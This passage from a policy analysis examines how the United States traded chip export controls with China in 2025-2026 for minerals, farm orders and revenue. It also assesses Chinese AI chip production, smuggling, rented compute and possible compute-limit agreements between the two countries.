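Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the chips were a concession in return for magnets, which made a policy reversal look like a successful bargain. Rhodium Group noted that this contradicted Bessent, who had assured senators in June that Washington was not trading chips for rare earths. Chinese officials said that the United States had acted on its own and that China had not asked for the change, so by their account China owed nothing for it.

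The timing somewhat weakens Lutnick's account, since magnet shipments had begun to recover in June. Negotiators could have privately promised H20 sales in London and announced them later, but the concessions on software and ethane are enough to explain what China got there. Nvidia's lobbying is the other likely cause. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump four days before the announcement, and the administration then repeated the company's argument that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group thinks both the lobbying and pressure from China's mineral licences contributed, which seems right.

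In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips they were now allowed to sell in China. Just Security points out that the US constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the main export-control law bars the government from charging for licences. The arrangement raised very little money. Chinese regulators questioned whether the H20 was secure and discouraged companies from buying it, so sales were negligible.

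### A rule against evasion, and the truce at Busan

The next exchange involved a control that the administration had probably not designed to be traded. US law restricts exports to more than a thousand Chinese companies on a blacklist called the Entity List. A listed company could avoid the restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 29, 2025, the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones. *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025) reported that this "Affiliates Rule" could affect tens of thousands of companies. The department said the rule closed a significant loophole.

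China responded on October 9 with its widest controls yet. They covered more rare earths and applied to some goods made outside China. A foreign manufacturer would need Chinese permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China would decide case by case whether to allow the metals to be used in making the most advanced chips, so the controls also threatened the supply of AI hardware. The next day Trump announced an extra 100% tariff, to start in November.

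Neither measure took full effect. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and Trump reduced overall tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%. *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that China agreed to resume buying American soybeans and to keep exporting rare earths. China then suspended its October controls for a year, along with its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until November 10, 2026 (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

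The Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks when Washington suspended it. Unlike the ethane control, it was plainly meant for security, to stop blacklisted companies from getting the goods by another route. Washington accepted a known gap in its controls in return for minerals and farm sales. China gave up a new restriction too, but it kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), notes that a separate ban on supplying the American military also stayed in place.

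### A faster chip for a larger share

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20 and is well suited to training. In January the administration got around the Constitution's ban on export taxes by charging a 25% tariff when the chips entered the United States, which they have to pass through for testing.

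Trump said Xi had responded positively, but he announced no Chinese commitment in return. This was the weakest of the four trades as a bargain between states. Nvidia got a market and the Treasury a possible source of income, while China got an offer it had not publicly asked for and was in no hurry to accept.

By mid-May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Beijing, which wanted to protect its own chip industry, later let a few companies buy limited quantities. If all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 25 were subject to the 25% charge, the US government would have collected about $600 million, which is small compared with the stakes that both supporters and opponents of the controls describe.

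### "Off the table" in 2026

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the Beijing summit in May 2026 did not cover chip controls. The American side wanted aircraft orders, farm sales and a steadier supply of rare earths. Greer gave China a passing grade on rare earths, saying that licences sometimes moved slowly but that supplies had improved after American officials complained, according to ABC Color's *Greer dice que los semiconductores no se trataron durante la cumbre* (2026).

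On September 25, the day after Trump received Xi at the White House, Greer was firmer, saying that the United States had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* reported that he also called the best American chips "crown jewels" and said that conversations about them were not really happening in the trade talks. The two sides extended the truce from November 10 to January 10, 2027.

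Greer's line is less clear than it sounds. The Commerce Department had also defended the Affiliates Rule on national security grounds, and the administration suspended it anyway. The existing controls could also still affect the bargain even though they were kept out of the talks. According to the technology consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement. He thought Beijing had probably sought assurances on this in September.

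The published terms of the truce contain no general American promise to stop adding controls, but for much of the period the administration behaved as if it had made one. It reportedly froze new export controls before trade talks in Stockholm in the summer of 2025. In 2026 Trump's wish for good relations with Xi delayed the rule on rented chips by months. The United States mainly gave China restraint in these months, which is easy to offer but leaves no written terms to consult when the two sides disagree about what they agreed.

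The delay let some of China's largest technology companies keep renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia and Japan. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller cites estimates that chips rented abroad supply a fifth of these companies' AI computing power, and says the share could have risen to a third in 2027.

### The November rule

The Commerce Department released the rule on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Unusually, its press release (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the department to issue it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had wanted a less restrictive approach than Bessent, Greer and Secretary of State Marco Rubio did. Asked about the split, Trump said that one view was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to "do what you have to do",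 and that neither was wrong.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy for Biden, attributes the rule to the espionage scandal at Nvidia, which had just forced Huang to resign (he returned a week later with Trump's help). Bessent had been pressing for a rule for months, so the scandal probably determined when the rule came out, not whether anyone wanted it.

Suppliers now need a licence if a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates that this equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting its work among them. According to National Law Review, exporters must also keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to provide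 those records as a warning sign.

The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reported that BIS will consider applications case by case. Washington can now grant or withdraw permission for Chinese companies to rent chips, which it could not do when they rented them freely. Rented computing is also the form of relief that the United States could take back most easily. US officials insist that the controls are not up for negotiation, but the rule has made such a negotiation easier to design.

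China's commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting still went ahead and was warm. On November 24, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to January 27, 2027.

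China therefore held back its strongest leverage, the rare-earth restrictions, at least at first. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls, and that restoring the restrictions would wreck the truce. Her explanation, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, also fits the two-month extension, which keeps the minerals flowing while leaving the threat in place for the next talks.

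Other disputes continued. The day after China extended the suspension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. China has since announced that it will require export licences for some walking robots and their parts from December 29, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that American officials also complain that China has not eased rare-earth supplies as it promised.

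### Did any concession buy a limit on AI?

| Date | What Washington did with its controls | What it got in return | AI agreement at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, London | Agreed to lift controls on design software and ethane | More regular mineral exports | None |
| July to August 2025 | Reopened H20 sales | 15% of revenue, and magnets by Lutnick's account | None |
| October 2025, Busan | Suspended the Affiliates Rule and cut tariffs | Pause in the wider rare-earth controls, soybean orders | None |
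| December 2025 | Opened H200 sales | 25% charge | None |
| September 2026, Washington | No announced change | No announced trade for controls | Dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Tightened controls on rented chips | Nothing | Human role in major military decisions, by Bessent's account |

On the public record, Washington has never obtained a limit on AI in exchange for a chip concession. In 2025 it traded chip concessions for minerals, farm orders and money, and the AI agreements of 2026 came while it was holding its controls steady or tightening them. Greer, who attended the AI talks between Bessent and He Lifeng in September, said nobody raised export controls there.

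Chinese delegates in Geneva had already tied progress on AI safety to the removal of the chip controls in 2024, former Biden officials have said, according to The Korea Times. They got no relief, and China later agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel without it. This suggests that small agreements on AI do not require easing the chip controls. It is little evidence of what a large agreement would require, since the United States never asked for a limit on training or compute.

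A private understanding remains possible. Triolo thinks neither government would admit to progress on export controls, because each faces domestic opponents who would call it a concession. But a deal trading chips for limits on AI would require some visible Chinese restraint, and none has appeared.

### Did the trades teach China to ask for more?

Just Security argued in the autumn of 2025 that once Washington had agreed to bargain over export controls, China would press for further relaxation and other governments would become less willing to copy the American controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments have little reason to let their companies lose sales over a rule that Washington might soon trade away for soybean purchases.

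The prediction about China has only partly come true. By September 2026 China's official summaries of the talks no longer mentioned export controls, which Xi had raised regularly with Biden. Greater confidence in Chinese chips may be the reason. China made no public demand before the largest relaxation, the H200 decision, or before Trump suggested in November that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. Nvidia asked for looser controls much more persistently than Chinese diplomats did.

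China did learn that its own restrictions work. It restricted rare earths in April 2025, and in June the United States agreed to lift its new controls on design software. When China threatened much wider restrictions in October, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule within five weeks. China has since treated new American controls as a breach of the truce. The evidence that China learned this lesson is much better than the evidence that it keeps asking for more chips. But China might have learned it even if Washington had refused to discuss export controls. The magnet shortage had closed Ford's factory, and to end the shortage Washington would have had to make concessions on tariffs or something else.

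The main argument for the trades is that they preserved the truce and therefore the talks. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that the two sides would not have extended the tariff truce if they had stopped talking. The AI dialogue also began at friendly summits, which would have been difficult to hold while tariffs were above 100% and American factories were short of magnets.

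This argument is strong for the trades at London and Busan, where each side withdrew a measure that was hurting the other. It does not justify selling the H20 and H200, because nobody has shown that China would have ended the truce without those sales. The argument is weaker still after November, when Washington imposed a serious new control three days before a summit and the summit, the truce and the AI talks all survived. Washington's months of restraint may have been more than it needed to maintain the relationship.

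One case is weak evidence, though, and the consequences may still come. The tariff truce expires on January 10, and China's pause on the critical minerals ban ends on January 27. Guo pointed out that Trump also has less to offer since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

Just Security recommended that the administration state in advance which controls it would never trade and keep the others for bargaining. Greer came close to doing so in September. But Washington had already suspended one security rule in exchange for soybeans and rare earths, and China's reaction to the November rule shows that it does not accept the distinction between controls that can be traded and those that cannot.

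## How long will chip controls give the United States leverage?

Chip controls give the United States leverage only while they harm China, and that harm will shrink if Chinese companies make more of their own chips or find other ways to get compute. Suppose the controls do 10 units of harm a year, and this rate halves every two years. Lifting them for a year is worth 10 units to China today and 5 in two years. Lifting them permanently is worth about 29 units today, the sum of all the harm still to come, and about 14 in two years.

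A leader that intends to trade its controls therefore has reason to do so early, while the follower will concede the most for relief. The follower has reason to wait for a smaller demand, but it loses about 14 units to the controls over the two years it waits. If the leader demands concessions worth 25 units today, the follower gains by waiting only if it expects to concede less than about 11 later. The two sides may also disagree about how fast the harm from the controls is shrinking. A follower that expects it to halve every year values permanent relief at only 14 units today, so it would reject the demand for 25.

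A deal can also break down after both sides have signed it, because the controls harm the follower less over time. Suppose the follower loses 6 units a year by accepting a limit on AI. After about 18 months, relief from the controls is worth less to it than that, so the threat to restore them no longer gives it enough reason to comply.

All of this reverses if the controls are doing the follower more harm over time. A follower whose need for compute grows faster than its supply will concede more for relief next year than this year, so the leader gains by waiting and the follower should want to settle soon. The second path below assumes that the harm doubles over two years before it starts to halve. The evidence from late 2026 fits that path better than a steady decline, though nobody can reliably quantify either.

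| Years from now | A year of relief if the cost halves every two years | A year of relief if the cost doubles first, then halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 5 |

### Chinese chips and the memory they need

Chinese companies are making many more AI chips than they did a year ago. Huawei will ship about 1.5 million in 2026, twice its 2025 total, according to insiders quoted in a Wall Street Journal report that 張 summarises. *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026*, from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, forecasts that Chinese makers will ship a combined 2.1 million high-end chips for data centres, an increase of 136%.

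Defenders of the controls have tended to underestimate Chinese chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It called these assumptions very aggressive because the first was double the highest public estimate. Huawei shipped 812,000 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The paper's argument still holds because it allowed for about that much output. Even on its assumptions, Huawei would supply only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

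The share falls because Nvidia's chips are better and improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chips had about ten times the peak speed of the best Chinese chips in 2018, and that this lead had since narrowed to three times, based on Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. More recent comparisons are less favourable to China. In *AI American Dream*, Feith put Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's and thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

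Chinese manufacturers plan to raise output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. They will also need far more high-bandwidth memory than China can make. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet produced this memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with own-brand memory but has not disclosed who makes that memory.

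Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte would rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. The second change offsets much of the first, so the overall gap in computing would only about halve. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its computing output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times that much memory would raise the figure to about 11%.

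Rising prices are also evidence of a shortage. Huawei raised the price of its forthcoming Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Since Washington tightened its memory controls in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have bought much of their high-bandwidth memory on the grey market, often at several times what foreign buyers pay. This memory is scarce everywhere, so the controls do not account for the whole increase. But the price of the older Ascend 910C has also risen by more than a fifth since January, when it should be falling if Chinese supply were catching up with demand.

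### What market share leaves out

People most often cite Chinese companies' share of their home market to show that the controls are losing their force. In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce (2025) predicted that Chinese chips would take about 50% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, with imports such as the H200 taking nearly 30%. By August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the Chinese share at nearly 90%. A month later, according to The Korea Times, the firm put Chinese suppliers' share of the AI server market at 79% and foreign suppliers' share at 21%, down from 34% in 2025.

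These forecasts fit poorly with a count of chips by the research firm IDC. Baptista and Pan reported in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Nvidia still supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, and Huawei 28%. The firms may be counting different things. TrendForce's figures cover high-end chips or whole servers, and IDC did not say whether its Nvidia total includes smuggled chips.

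Even an accurate share would be a poor measure of leverage, because a country can reach a 100% domestic share by refusing all imports, which would leave it with fewer chips. Something like this happened in early 2026, when Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% from a year earlier and total shipments of graphics processors, the type that developers use most for training, fell 26%. Sales of other AI chips, including many that companies use only to run finished models, rose by nearly 80%.

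Meanwhile, the rest of the world was adding compute much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the combined peak arithmetic capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because that work depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let it sell to China, provided almost three-quarters of the capacity for running agents. These capacities are theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked its method on the Chinese model Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell chip reached only about half the predicted rate.

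On the same measure, that chip can do as much agent work as eight H200s. The relief Washington has offered therefore loses value even if China's own chips do not improve, because each year an H200 provides a smaller share of what a competitive developer needs.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling have risen. Epoch AI's earlier median estimate was that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China through 2025. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* gives Epoch's estimate as about two million advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. SemiAnalysis, which measured the chips by the electricity they draw, traced more than 1.5 gigawatts of banned Nvidia hardware to China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* equates this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. The estimates are hard to compare because their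 units differ, but the newer ones imply that the controls have kept fewer chips from China than most earlier studies assumed.

Smuggling may still bring in more computing power than Huawei makes. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group that favours tight controls, assumes that smugglers will take 4% of American chip production in 2026, or about 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The institute estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips.

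Smugglers charge for the risk, so the controls still raise prices for buyers. Black-market prices recently doubled, according to a Financial Times report cited by Expansión. In one American case, prosecutors say the defendants set up substitute servers and moved identification labels to deceive auditors, while $510 million of equipment went to China's Alibaba.

Renting has been simpler, because it generally needed no American licence until November. According to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Direct sales to Chinese customers make up only 2.2% of Nvidia's revenue. But udn's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reported in December that the DIGITIMES analyst Weng Shu-ting estimates China's share of Nvidia's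 data-centre business at 15% to 25%, including smuggling, rentals and Chinese-owned data centres abroad.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that Chinese developers depend on these routes. He concluded that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 were trained at least partly on Blackwell chips, based on traces that training hardware leaves in a model's numbers. DeepSeek also worked with Huawei so that V4 would run well on Ascend chips from the day it was released, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chinese chips seem to be replacing Nvidia's for running models sooner than for training them.

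Washington may be able to recover leverage it loses to smuggling and renting, but once SMIC has learned to make a chip, Washington cannot reverse that. If it closes a rental route, as it tried to do with the November rule, the controls hurt China more again. Weng has cut the forecast for Nvidia's 2027 sales by 500,000 chips, partly because of that rule, and expects the effect to begin in the first quarter. If new routes do not open, American leverage could be greater in 2027 than in 2026.

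### Copying models and using fewer chips

Distillation gives a Chinese developer some of the benefit of American compute without any American chips. The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). This may overstate the effect of distillation, because smuggled chips, published research and good engineering also help China keep up, and their effects are hard to separate.

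If distillation matters even half that much, the United States could increase its leverage by making American models harder to copy. A developer that could no longer learn easily from a stronger model would have to discover more for itself, which takes experiments and therefore chips. Even a company that copies needs chips to serve its customers, because every answer its model gives takes computing power.

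People usually credit DeepSeek's success to more efficient algorithms. Training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments, and used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* describes this efficiency as a response to scarcity, not as proof that computing power no longer matters.

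More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of ability, which matters if the aim is to keep China from building a particular dangerous model. They do much less to close a gap between competitors. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and an American company can apply them to many more chips. A better algorithm also makes each extra chip more productive, so a developer that discovers one may want more chips.

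### What refusing the H200 suggests

When Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 chips. In January 2026 Chinese officials first told companies to pause their purchases, then to buy only when "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) points out that officials did not define the word, so they could relax the rule if Chinese models fell too far behind.

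Beijing relaxed its restrictions on H200 chips in July. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), American licences are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing requires most of them to stay outside the mainland. Chinese developers can use those chips without taking sales from Huawei at home.

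Beijing probably wasn't pretending not to want the chips to avoid making concessions for them. Washington had asked the Chinese government for nothing in return, so refusing them gave up computing power without sparing it any concession. Officials also feared tampering, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. 張 reports that senior officials, including Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, were insulted when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep it dependent on American technology. Ding reportedly warned big AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

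Ding also oversees the body that approves mergers and directs research money in the chip industry, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. An official in that position will subtract the harm to Chinese chipmakers from the benefit to Chinese AI developers. If H200s are worth 10 units to the developers but do 7 units of harm to the chipmakers through lost sales and experience, the government values them at 3. An American negotiator who looked only at the developers' orders would ask for too much in return.

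The July decision suggests that this calculation depends on how severe the shortage is. Companies could more easily refuse the H200 while they were renting or smuggling better chips, so tighter enforcement might make Beijing willing to concede more for legal chips.

### Why compute is still scarce

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China was six to 18 months behind the United States in AI, mainly because it lacked computing power rather than talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). The remarks come from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. They are more credible than a public complaint about the controls because they were not aimed at American officials. But Liang had some reason to stress the shortage, since he was speaking to people whose money would buy chips.

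Liang estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* reported that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek only about 16,000, or 8% of what that one training run would need, not counting chips for research. Liang was still optimistic about Chinese hardware. In the same talk, he said it was about two years behind and that Nvidia was digging its own grave.

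DeepSeek plans to train on Huawei chips from late 2026 or early 2027. Liang called the move one of the company's biggest strategic bets, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. If this works, China will have replaced Nvidia's chips in training, the task where it has depended on them most. Only two of the 22 notable models that China had developed on its own by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Liang also expects limited chip production to hold back Chinese AI through 2028 and the shortage to ease substantially in about five years.

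Limits on chipmaking equipment are the main reason for the long delay. SMIC can print finer circuits with its older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Analysts quoted by 張 think China needs at least ten years to match today's extreme-ultraviolet machines, and one pessimistic estimate is 50 years.

Demand is growing as well. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* concluded that the gap between China's demand for computing and its supply was still widening, even as Chinese chipmakers grew. In a Bloomberg survey, Chinese executives expected domestic chips to take 46% of their AI chip budgets over the next year, up from 30%, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. Four-fifths also said they were over budget on infrastructure. The controls can constrain a company more even as it buys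 more Chinese chips each year, if its customers' use of AI grows faster than those purchases.

This supports the second path in the table, in which relief becomes more valuable and then less valuable. Washington should not necessarily wait until 2028 to make an offer, though, because an agreement to slow AI is most useful before the dangerous systems exist, and on some forecasts they will arrive before the value of relief peaks.

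### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

TrendForce says that restrictions have led China to build its own AI supply chain faster. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has argued the same for years, though he has an interest in selling more chips. The argument is plausible because few Chinese companies wanted to adapt their software to Huawei's chips when they could buy Nvidia's freely. The controls gave Huawei customers, and with them revenue and experience. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

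It is unclear whether the controls sped up China's chip industry, because the record does not show how the industry would have grown without them. China had set out to replace foreign chips well before October 2022, notably in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025. The gap in chip speed that Epoch AI measured was also narrowing before the main controls began. China became the leading producer of solar panels and batteries without a comparable American ban to push it. But if Nvidia's chips had stayed available, Beijing might have spent less on domestic AI chips, and Chinese companies might have ignored them.

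Banning Nvidia's chips creates demand for Huawei's, but banning the best chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. The equipment ban also creates customers for Chinese toolmakers. Beijing now requires new chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, and the largest of these, Naura, increased its revenue by 30% in the first half of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.

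The H200 decision came close to testing whether looser controls would slow China's push for self-reliance. Washington loosened a control, and China kept pushing. Critics can reply that the change came too late, since a government that has lost its supply once will not trust it again. Either way, loosening the controls now is unlikely to slow Chinese chipmaking much. If the controls sped it up, that is a stronger reason not to have imposed them in 2022 than to lift them in 2026.

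### The allies who keep the cost high

Other governments control several of the products that China finds hardest to replace. ASML makes its lithography machines in the Netherlands, and Japan makes other essential chipmaking tools. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of the world's advanced high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips and is a route for smuggling them. Nine people there are accused of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They declared Japan as the destination, but 74 of the servers reached China.

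If the Dutch government let ASML sell its best machines to China, the American ban on Nvidia chips would lose much of its long-term value. Dutch cooperation probably does more to preserve American leverage past 2028 than any rule about the H200.

Beijing's preference for domestic tools complicates the allies' choice. If Chinese factories will stop buying Dutch and Japanese equipment as soon as they can, the companies that make it have less to lose in the long run by complying with controls, but they also have more reason to sell as much as possible before the market closes.

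American allies find it hard to plan around US chip policy. Trump scrapped Biden's rule limiting worldwide chip exports in May 2025, then loosened controls on sales to China while Congress worked to tighten them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says this inconsistency leaves companies and governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan deeply uncertain. It says the inconsistency also gives middle powers a reason to build their own AI systems and depend less on the United States.

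### Chatham House and the defenders of the controls

Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, for three reasons. Smuggling grows faster than governments can stop it. Better algorithms let developers advance without the best hardware, as DeepSeek did. And countries may benefit more from spreading AI through their economies than from having the strongest model, which would make smaller models that need fewer chips more valuable. The institute does not, however, argue for abolishing the controls.

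It recommends several layers of controls, which a rival would find harder to get around than any single one. Governments would set thresholds for the compute that can train powerful models, check who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and restrict which queries people can run and at what scale. The United States has since adopted part of this approach with its rule on rented chips.

Defenders of the controls, including CFR and Feith, reply that even imperfect enforcement has left China with a small fraction of the compute the United States has, and that this fraction is likely to shrink. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on global problems, goes further, arguing that China keeps up only because of American help, including access to American chips. On this view, the leaks that Chatham House describes are a reason to repair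 the controls.

Defenders of chip controls have the stronger argument about algorithms, because the founder of DeepSeek, Chatham House's main example, names compute as the biggest constraint. Chatham House is more persuasive about adoption, because a Chinese factory or hospital may get most of what it needs from a year-old model. But widespread use also takes a lot of computing, so a country that cares mainly about adoption may still want chips.

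Despite its title, the Chatham House article says little about bargaining. It shows that the controls will not stop China from developing advanced AI, but the United States could still trade them for concessions as long as getting around them is expensive. Defenders of the controls mostly want to keep them in place, and their forecasts run only to 2027 or 2028. If Liang is right that the shortage will ease by about 2031, a government that refuses to trade until then will have much less to offer.

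## What terms could the leader and the follower both accept?

If the United States decided to trade its chip controls while China still wanted relief from them, the two governments would have to agree on what to limit, and that choice would largely determine which gave up more. In the example below, the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20. The real American advantage is probably larger, about seven to one by Epoch AI's estimates.

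### Four limits on compute

A freeze would keep the leader at 100 units and the follower at 20. A follower that expected to catch up would object, but the leader would also give up growth. If both sides would otherwise have grown by 50% in the next year, the leader would forgo 50 units and the follower only 10.

Under a common ceiling of 100, a follower growing by 50% a year would catch up in about four years, while the leader could not grow. The leader would prefer a higher ceiling, but if both grew at that rate, a ceiling of 500 would not limit either state for about four years.

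If both sides' compute grew by 50% a year, the leader would go from 100 units to 225 in two years and the follower from 20 to 45. The ratio would still be five to one, but the absolute gap would grow from 80 units to 180. Whether the larger gap matters depends on what the compute is for. The Institute for Progress estimates the American lead from the ratio of training compute, and by that reasoning the follower would stay about as many months behind as before. But if the outcome of a crisis depended on how many AI agents each side could run at once, the leader's margin would more than double. People who want to slow AI down would also object, because total compute would rise from 120 units to 270.

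A 5:3 ratio, like the one agreed at Washington in 1922, would allow the leader 100 units and let the follower triple its compute from 20 units to 60. The leader would object to that increase. The follower might object to a treaty that made it permanently inferior, as many Japanese officers did. Cutting the leader to 33 units and leaving the follower at 20 would give the same ratio. Chips go out of date within a few years, so the leader could make the cut by not replacing old ones, but its companies would fight hard against it.

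| Limit | Leader and follower | Follower's share | Most likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 and 20 | 17% | A follower that is catching up loses its chance |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 and 100, once the follower catches up | 50% | The leader loses its whole advantage |
| Equal growth of 50% a year | 225 and 45 after two years | 17% | The follower sees the absolute gap widen |
| 5:3 ratio | 100 and 60 | 38% | The leader must let the follower triple its compute |

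The bargaining range allows a rough comparison of these limits if we treat a share of compute as a share of the prize. In the earlier example, a follower with a 30% chance of winning could agree with the leader on any share from 20% to 40%, and only the 5:3 ratio falls in that range. With a 15% chance, the range was 5% to 25%, so both sides would accept a freeze or equal growth, but the leader would reject the ratio. The common ceiling falls outside the range in both cases. The exact percentages mean little because compute is only part of what the two sides are competing for, but none of the four limits suits both sides in both cases.

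### Making an unequal deal easier to sign

An expiry date helps most when the follower fears staying behind permanently. Suppose that without a deal the follower's compute would double every year and the leader's would grow by half. After two years the follower would have gone from 20 units to 80 and the leader from 100 to 225, so the ratio would have fallen from five to one to less than three to one. A permanent freeze would prevent the follower from catching up, while a two-year freeze would only delay it. The drawback is that both sides would spend the two years preparing for the end of the freeze, and the leader might use the time to find better training methods.

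The follower's limit could also rise in steps, for example from 20 units to 60 over four years, with each yearly increase of ten units depending on a clean inspection. Until the last increase, the follower would have something to lose by cheating. But a higher limit is worth little to a country that cannot make enough chips to reach it, so China would probably want chip relief on the same schedule. It would then again have to decide whether it could trust the relief to continue.

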